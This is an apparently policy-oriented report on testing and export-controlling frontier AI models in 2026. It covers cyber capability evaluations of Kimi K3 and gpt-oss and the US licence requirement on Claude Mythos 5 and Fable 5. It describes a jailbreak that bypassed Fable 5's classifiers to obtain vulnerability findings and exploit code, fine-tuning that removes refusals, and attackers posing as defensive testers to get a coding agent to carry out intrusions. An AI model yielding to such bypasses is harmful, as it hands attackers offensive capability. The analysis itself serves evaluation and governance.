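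A token cap also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed the network attack later used to test Kimi K3. A laboratory with a 10-million-token cap would have concluded that none of the models could do it. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks that take a human about 2 hours with 80 per cent reliability, and that raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased this to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because AISI had described the longest task in the set as taking 12 hours.

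Extra computing helps more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger budget added an average of 12 percentage points on FrontierMath but only 0.3 points on a set of medical conversations. The gain also depends on the starting budget. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, raising the cap from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added just over 1 point, while raising it from 1 million added much more. If the success rate is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability. If it has levelled off, the model may have reached its limit, or a poor choice of tools may have held it back.

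Results can also change if testers limit money instead of tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that one 100-million-token run of the network attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run the DeepSeek model about 71 times. The extra attempts might make up for some of its lower ability, unless it got stuck at the same step every time. Comparing models at equal cost is closer to the choice an attacker faces than comparing them at equal tokens, which measures capability per attempt.

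### Further training, safeguards and OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Testing only the released version would not have shown how capable other people might make it with further training. So before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained their own versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and did not publish those versions' weights.

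The assumed attacker had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. This assumption matters as much as any score, because attackers range from someone with only a laptop to a government, and those with more resources could do more.

One biology test shows how safeguards affect scores. It required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts scored about 20 per cent. The released version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the specially trained version scored above the experts. Reading the zero as a lack of knowledge would have been a serious mistake. Because it measured the safeguards, it is the wrong number for classifying the model's weights, although it is relevant to hosted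 access.

The specially trained model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after OpenAI gave it extra training data for that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one biology test and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with a browser.

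The training had little effect on hacking ability. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no model in the study completed a simulated network attack without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. These scores are now out of date, because several models have since completed much longer simulated attacks.

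OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful extra help, or uplift, towards creating a known threat. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it used its own most effective training methods, which few attackers could match.

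Even this "worst case" is a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, the agent's tools were simple, and they did not put back biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not give the competing open-weight models the same treatment, so the comparison probably underestimates those models.

The same issue arises when a developer tries to remove an ability. Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and planned to publish the model's weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A low score for the published version would support the claim about that version, but would not show how much of the ability further training could restore. OpenAI's small gains in hacking with gpt-oss are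 not much of a guide, because nobody had deliberately weakened that model's hacking ability.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot presented the model and shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two agencies could run.

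In ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, a model receives a known vulnerability in V8 and has to turn it into a working exploit. Testers score progress up a ladder:

1. The model reaches the faulty code and reproduces a crash.
2. It gains the ability to read and write memory that should be off limits.
3. It takes control of the order in which the program runs its instructions.
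4. It runs any code it chooses, which can give an attacker control of the target.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has 100 million tokens per attempt. The table combines the results with the closed models' average ExploitBench score from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

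| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran code of its choice | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, reached step 11 on average in the network attack.

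The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore mainly measures ability. It can be used to judge how far K3 lags behind the American models, but not which service would help a criminal more.

The test conditions may have overstated K3's capability in some ways and understated it in others. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, and its builders had deliberately included a route through it, so a real network could be harder to attack. But when AISI tested GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model on the same network, it said its setup probably slightly underestimated open-weight models because it had not tuned its methods to them. If the same was true of K3, a determined team could have got better results from it.

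The small number of attempts adds more uncertainty. One success in ten gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate of under 1 to about 45 per cent, and six in ten gives about 26 to 88 per cent, so the two intervals overlap. The overall ranking is more reliable than either figure because every measure in the table supports it. K3's position on AISI and CAISI's common scale of cyber ability was less certain than the other models' because it was based only on ExploitBench.

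### What zero out of 41 rules out

Kimi K3 never reached the top of the ExploitBench ladder, but that does not make its true success rate zero. Suppose each of the 41 tasks is an independent draw with the same chance of success, p. The highest p that would still produce 41 failures at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution to this equation:

(1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. If the rate were 2 per cent, the model would fail all 41 tasks about 44 per cent of the time, yet an attacker using it would have an 87 per cent chance of exploiting a given flaw within 100 independent attempts.

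This calculation is approximate, since the 41 vulnerabilities differ in difficulty and all come from the same browser engine. The model may have had no chance on some and a fair chance on others. Its success rate could also exceed 7 per cent with better tools or a larger budget, because the calculation allows only for bad luck under the same conditions.

The testers would need about 300 attempts without a success to get the limit below 1 per cent under the same assumptions. A machine-tool builder could easily repeat a measurement that many times, but suitable vulnerabilities are scarce, and repeating the same 41 tasks would reveal little about how the model performs on new ones.

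K3 scored 32 per cent because it made progress on the lower steps. An agency that counted only complete exploits would put K3 in the same class as a model that couldn't reproduce a crash. Partial scores show how close a model is to a working exploit, but an agency would have to decide how much a step towards an exploit matters when the exploit never works.

### What a second laboratory needs to know

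A report on an AI model cannot simply cite a test standard, as the machine-tool entry does. Before another laboratory could check a classification, it would need at least the following:

- The model: the exact version of the weights, any compression, the service that ran it and the setting for how long it reasons.
- Changes to the model: any further training, and which safeguards were on.
- The agent: the program around the model, its version, its tools and its access to the internet.
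- The instructions: the full text, including anything about permission, time or budget.
- The tasks: their version, how the testers selected them and whether the model could have seen the answers.
- The budget: the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and what counts towards each.
- The attempts: how many there were, whether the model could resubmit, and what feedback it received.
- The scoring: who or what judged success, and how the testers combined the attempts.
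- The results: the outcome of every attempt at every task, why each attempt ended, the margin of error, and whether the score was still rising at the cap.

Omitting small details about which system was tested can matter. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, so their figures do not exactly match those OpenAI published for the release. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) treats each combination of agent program and model as a separate system, and records the version of both. Some of its model identifiers include a date, but others are only a product name, which a developer could keep while changing the model behind it.

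The term "token" also needs a definition, because studies count tokens differently. AISI's 50 million tokens include everything the model reads, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step. The 115,000 tokens in the power-electronics study include only what the agent wrote. A laboratory that confused the two counts could give a model far too much computing or far too little.

Evaluators should also state what kind of attacker the test represents, because the appropriate budget depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, gave one developer 75 per cent on this point. The developer's policy tied the effort spent on elicitation to the resources of likely attackers but did not specify those resources, so another laboratory could follow the same policy and choose a budget a hundred times larger.

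Two laboratories that follow the same test procedure may still classify a model differently by chance. Suppose an agency controls any model that completes a simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would meet that threshold about 65 per cent of the time, so the two laboratories would disagree in about 45 per cent of cases.

With 50 attempts, the same model would meet the test more than 99 per cent of the time. But the result would then be uncertain for a model with a 2 per cent success rate, which would have a 64 per cent chance of meeting the test. The agency therefore has to fix the number of attempts before testing starts. Otherwise a laboratory could stop early to clear a model, or keep going until the model succeeded.

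## The June 2026 licence requirement on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. No entry on the Commerce Control List covered the models, and BIS had published no test for classifying them. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

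The requirement lasted 18 days. Reporters obtained Commerce's letters, but they contain little technical reasoning. Most of the published technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting the requirement lifted.

### One model, two products

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the model's hacking skill emerged as it got better at reasoning about code and working without help, although Anthropic had not trained it for hacking. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, so foreign organisations already had access to a model of this class ten days before the licence requirement.

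On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5 went to the general public. On Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that these classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

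Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that at launch, the cybersecurity classifiers blocked both clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which a defender might also request. Anthropic also set them to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Someone can therefore bypass a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous if the bypass works only on requests within that margin. The main factual dispute in June was whether a bypass of Fable 5 had gone beyond the margin.

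### From the Amazon report to the third letter

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon would not discuss the details. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. Nolan cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

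Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this wording from a copy that Bloomberg saw. The requirement extended to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

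Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. White House officials said they had first spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Defense One (2026) reported that the shutdown could disrupt work at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect US government systems.

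Lutnick sent two more letters before the end of the month. The table shows who needed a licence after each one.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Every foreign person | Every foreign person |
| 26 June | Every foreign person except staff of approved organisations and of Anthropic | Every foreign person |
| 30 June | Nobody | Nobody |

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the second letter listed the approved organisations in an annex, which Lutnick reserved the right to change "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

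Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. On the day Commerce lifted the requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the legal requirement ended.

### How an is-informed letter works

The June letter was an is-informed letter, so it took effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

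BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and Just Security notes that they often precede a broader public restriction. A chip company that receives one loses some sales but can usually keep serving its other customers. Anthropic's letter covered every foreign customer, and it also affected American customers because the company could not tell the two groups apart.

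The main advantage of an is-informed letter is speed. If an item is about to reach a weapons programme, the government cannot wait eight months for a rule. But a letter to one company gives other companies no criteria to apply. It also involves fewer checks inside the government. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified in July that the June letter had no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters.

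Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that heard Kessler, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. But Commerce had few alternatives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so officials improvise with powers written for other purposes.

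### The two legal grounds

Commerce based the letter on two powers. The first was section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

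In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed section 1758's procedure for identifying such technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler's testimony does not fully answer their question. An is-informed letter may need no interagency review, but section 1758 requires the departments to identify the technology jointly. If they had never identified these models, or a category that included them, section 1758 looks like a weak ground for the is-informed letter.

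The second power, § 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user", or be put to a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick cited this risk in his letter. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding a factual basis in the public record.

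Lawyers were more surprised by how far Commerce extended the second power. The rule applies to particular countries and a particular kind of user, but the letter covered every foreign person, whatever their purpose. Mayer Brown called this "without precedent". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

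The worldwide scope is defensible because a requirement limited to Chinese and Russian addresses would be easy to evade. An intelligence officer can use a hosted model through a front company in a friendly country. But the same argument would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service. It also applies poorly to Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could supervise.

Both grounds also depend on the disputed claim that using a hosted model counts as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought a blanket ban would need the further justification that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The case for the control therefore depended heavily on technical evidence.

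### The government's case

The government's best evidence concerned the underlying model's ability. On one cyber test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* attributes these scores to OpenAI and CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

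US intelligence agencies had also tried a Mythos model on their own systems. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director reported that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* dates the remark to 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter.

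That remark is second-hand, and an unnamed US official later qualified it, saying that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026). The reports do not name the version, but the agencies had probably tested Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 was only two days old when Warner spoke. Even the official's narrower account would worry any government, because classified systems are among those it most wants to protect.

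Fable 5 gave the public access to the same underlying model, with safeguards to keep users from its most dangerous abilities, so bypassing them could matter much more than bypassing a weaker model's safeguards. Amazon was also a credible source because it had invested in Anthropic and had a commercial reason to want Fable 5 to succeed, although it develops its own models too. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns about possible bypasses.

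Foreign intelligence use also had a reported precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got Anthropic's coding agent to help by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The attackers needed only access to a hosted model and a plausible story. Fable 5 was considerably more capable than the models available in 2025.

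Officials may have had evidence that somebody was already misusing Fable 5. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass Amazon found. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. If officials had good evidence, it would be the strongest reason for acting within hours.

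David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the control after he refused. Sacks claimed the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler later denied that the decision came from a phone call and told Congress that officials had acted on their own evaluation of what could happen if the model spread. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer does not make clear whether CAISI had tested the Amazon method before Lutnick sent the letter.

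Reversibility is another argument for a short suspension while officials investigate. If a government wrongly blocks a hosted model, it can restore access a few weeks later, but it cannot undo a successful attack on a power grid. The argument is weaker for an indefinite suspension, especially one that also takes the model away from people who are repairing software.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter, described the bypass very differently. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass.

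Anthropic also argued that no safeguards are perfect. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, while a narrow one unlocks a specific behaviour. Anthropic said that its staff, outside organisations, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. It said that no leading developer could release anything if the government recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak.

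That argument is strong if Anthropic described the bypass correctly. A safeguard that stops most misuse and fails occasionally on low-risk requests may be good enough, particularly if the developer also watches for abuse. Anthropic was keeping Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. But the argument does not show that this bypass was low-risk, which was the point in dispute.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, officials either missed the weakness or considered it acceptable until Amazon reported it. But the claim comes from Anthropic's side, and the law did not require approval at the time.

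Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of advanced models by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

### The comparison tests

By 30 June Anthropic had run the Amazon tasks on other models, and it published these results:

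| Task | Models that could also do it |
|---|---|
| Identify the same vulnerabilities | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others |
| Write the one exploit demonstration | All eight models tested: Kimi K2.7, two GPT models (5.4 and 5.5) and five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 up to Opus 4.8 |

Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model. If the results are right, a foreign intelligence service gained nothing from these particular answers that it could not already have obtained.

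The results come only from Anthropic. Its June 30 post names the models but doesn't give the prompts, the tools or the number of attempts. These details matter because confirming a flaw in a file someone has pointed to is much easier than finding it in a large program. The post is also less reassuring than the company's first statement, which mentioned minor vulnerabilities but no exploit code.

Some outside experts supported Anthropic's general point. More than 80 security executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls. iTnews reports that they did not dispute that the Mythos-class models could find flaws and write working exploits, but said other models they used every day could do this too. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a security researcher who had reviewed the findings said the Amazon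 team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". The researcher's view carries more weight on the bypass, because most of the signatories had presumably not seen the report, and many of them wanted to keep using the models.

These findings are compatible with the government's evidence about the underlying model. Mythos 5 could be far better at hacking than GPT-5.5 even if the Amazon report contained only tasks that both could do. Anthropic's tests show how useful the reported answers were, but not the most that somebody could have extracted with the same technique. Like any elicitation result, the Amazon report gives only a lower bound on that. It could have shown that the bypass was harmless only if the researchers had also tried it on difficult, clearly dangerous tasks and failed.

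### The new filter

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. It also says the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker.

A block rate of 99 per cent would still let through one attempt in a hundred. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting past the filter at least once:

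1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Anthropic might notice the blocked attempts and close the account. The larger uncertainty is whether the filter would block other techniques. A filter trained on one method may recognise it very reliably and still miss an attacker's new variation.

The block rate also doesn't measure how often the filter stops legitimate work. A filter that blocked every request would score 100 per cent. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, but gives no rate. If programmers sent 10 million harmless requests a day, an increase of just 0.5 percentage points in the share wrongly blocked would stop another 50,000 of them. Those users would still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so they would lose quality more than access.

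CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick confirmed publicly that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported, but he gave no test results. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is harder for the government to explain why their failure against one technique justified withdrawing the model worldwide. CAISI may have judged them strong by industry standards but still too weak for a model this capable, and outsiders cannot tell without its results.

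### Weights, product or access?

The letter named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" as the controlled items. Commerce could have meant the weights, the products with their safeguards, or customers' access to them, and each reading has different consequences.

The weights fit the law best, because a company can send a file of weights abroad. But Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected foreign employees who worked with the weights, possibly including researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. And if the weights were the item, Commerce had little reason to name both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the two products used the same model.

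On 26 June, Commerce allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 but kept the requirement on Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, for four more days. If Commerce was classifying the products, one would expect the product with stronger safeguards to return first. Classification by product would still explain why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 received separate names and why a new filter could change Fable 5's status.

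That order makes more sense if Commerce was really controlling access. It could check the organisations that would use Mythos 5, but not the millions of Fable 5 users, so for them it had to rely on the filter. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted partners. For Mythos 5, the most important safeguard seems to have been the identity of the users. The exclusions for intrusion software similarly depend on who receives the information and for what purpose.

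This approach is sensible as security policy but fits badly with a system for classifying items. The definition of "technology" requires another item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use, and Mayer Brown observes that the letter did not identify one. BIS usually defines the item first and then decides which destinations and users need a licence. In June the item was unclear, and an exporter with a similar model could not have worked out whether the letter's reasoning applied to that model.

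### What evidence would have justified the control?

A direct test could have settled much of the dispute. Evaluators would choose hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can usually complete and weaker public models usually cannot, then give them to Fable 5 using the Amazon bypass. For example, Mythos 5 might complete 30 of 40 tasks and Opus 4.8 might complete 3. If Fable 5 with the bypass completed 25, the bypass would have exposed most of the underlying model's extra ability, and an immediate suspension would have been easy to defend. If it completed 3 or 4, the bypass would have given an attacker almost nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered.

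CAISI had the expertise to run such a test, Anthropic could have supplied Mythos 5 for the comparison, and the work might have taken only a few days. The government could reasonably have suspended Fable 5 during that time if it had evidence that an attacker was already using the bypass. But the test result alone would not have justified a control on Mythos 5, because its users did not need a bypass. The relevant evidence for Mythos 5 was how well Anthropic had checked its partners and whether any of them had given others access.

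To meet § 744.22(b), Commerce also needed evidence about military intelligence. The most direct evidence would have been account records linking a user to a foreign intelligence service. Officials could have kept the details classified and still told Anthropic which accounts to investigate. The four members of Congress offered to receive a classified briefing and asked Commerce whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

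Without that comparison, some observers suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. An administration official told Axios that the government saw less risk in other models on the market because none had reached the level of Mythos, and the published scores are consistent with that. But officials attributed the decision to a bypass, so the scores could explain it only if the bypass exposed the abilities that set Mythos apart.

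The decision to lift the control should have rested on evidence about the same questions. Testers who had not helped design the new filter could have tried variations of the Amazon technique, reported how many of the difficult tasks they completed, and measured how often the filter blocked harmless work. CAISI may have done some of this. But the decision in the 30 June letter rested largely on promises. According to Baran, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it released current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Mythos or Fable.

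Such promises are useful because they still apply when someone finds a new bypass, whereas a test result can go out of date. But because they describe how a company behaves, a competitor with an equally capable model could not tell from the June decision whether it needed a licence. Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, but it did not specify a test result that would count as such a change.

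Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI laboratories from being open with the government about their models. The Amazon researchers had looked for a weakness and reported it, as evaluators are supposed to do, and within days the product was unavailable worldwide. A company that expects the same response may hesitate to report a minor bypass, or may ask its testers to stop once they have found enough to satisfy a checklist.

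The official who spoke to Axios said any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. A developer cannot apply this threshold the way a chip designer can calculate total processing performance. The developer would need to know which tests define the Mythos level, under what conditions to run them, and whether the safeguards should be on or off.

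## Measuring danger against what is already available

In June 2026 Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got it to do. Withholding help at one source protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Export control agencies assess claims like this as questions of foreign availability. AI evaluators use a similar concept called uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a user could already do with other tools. Foreign availability compares products, while uplift compares what people can do with them, so the two can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

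### Four tests for a foreign equivalent

BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the US regulations, applies to items that the United States controls for national security reasons. A company that thinks a control is futile can submit evidence to BIS, which assesses it against four tests:

- Availability in fact: the country in question makes the item or can get it from a third country.
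- Foreign source: the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- Sufficient quantity: there is enough of the item to make the US control ineffective. For China and other "controlled countries", this means enough to meet their military needs.
- Comparable quality: the foreign item has the characteristics in the CCL entry and resembles the American one in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the reason for the control.

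The evidence can be ordinary, such as a sales brochure, a receipt, or an eyewitness account of a machine in operation. BIS also asks how much the foreign product depends on American technology.

If the Secretary of Commerce finds that all four tests are met, the control must normally end. The President can keep it on national security grounds, but the government must then negotiate with the supplier's country to end the availability. The talks can last at most 18 months, and if they fail, BIS removes the licence requirement for the affected destinations.

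Parts of the procedure are out of date. As of June 2026, its list of controlled countries still included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, all now NATO members, and it still provided for consulting COCOM.

Some of the tests fit AI models poorly. The quantity test means little for a file that anyone can copy, although a country also needs chips to run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s. The quality test assumes that an item has a CCL entry, and no entry described Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so Anthropic would have struggled to use Part 768 in June even if its comparison was sound. The foreign-source test seems to exclude weights published by an American developer, although a foreign intelligence service can download them as easily as Chinese weights.

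### A procedure that seldom removes a control

In 1977 Congress directed the government not to control goods that the Soviet bloc could freely get elsewhere, unless the President decided that national security required it. GAO reviewed the results in February 1988. By July 1987, Commerce had begun 35 assessments and finished nine. Only two of those led to decontrol, for automatic wafer saws and a type of infrared laser detector. In three cases, including floppy disks, Commerce decided the existing rules didn't require a licence. In the other four, it found no foreign availability.

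The finished cases took 16 months on average, although the law envisaged 90 days. Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding when the Defense Department disagreed. Its officials told GAO that Defense often disputed drafts that found availability but had never opposed a draft that found none. Few companies had asked for an assessment, as GAO (1987) had told Congress a year earlier.

The procedure then fell out of use. The assessment BIS began in September 2014 was the first in more than 20 years, according to a statement from SEMI, a trade association for chip equipment makers, in Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling*. That assessment is also the only example in BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*.

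That case concerned anisotropic plasma dry etching machines, which cut fine, straight-sided patterns into silicon. SEMI argued that China already made comparable machines. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), BIS visited a chip factory using a Chinese machine and a Chinese manufacturer whose machines met the control parameters. In February 2015, BIS announced that the control was ineffective.

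In May 2015, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers. The Wassenaar members agreed that December to drop the entry, and BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) removed it from the CCL, 26 months after SEMI's petition. But by 2024 BIS had put some of the more advanced dry-etching machines back on the list with new parameters.

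Counting Part 768 cases understates how often availability loosens a control, because most loosening happens in the yearly Wassenaar revisions. For example, the same 2016 rule raised the computer threshold from 8 to 12.5 weighted teraflops and changed the parameters for digital data recorders to avoid controlling products that are mainly commercial. Neither change required proof that a particular foreign factory made an equivalent product.

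Part 768 excludes the encryption items that the government moved from the munitions list to the CCL in 1996. The Wassenaar members instead wrote an exemption for mass-market products into the encryption rules. Roughly, it covers products that anyone can buy from ordinary retailers and install without much help, and whose encryption the user cannot easily change. American products qualify on the same terms as foreign ones, and the exporter doesn't have to find a foreign equivalent.

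A similar exemption for AI would have a perverse effect. Fable 5 was on sale to the public, so it would look like a mass-market product even if no other model had similar capabilities. The exemption made sense for software that nobody could recall from millions of customers' computers, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours.

### Uplift and the comparison group

To measure uplift, researchers give similar people the same task and let only some of them use the model:

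uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

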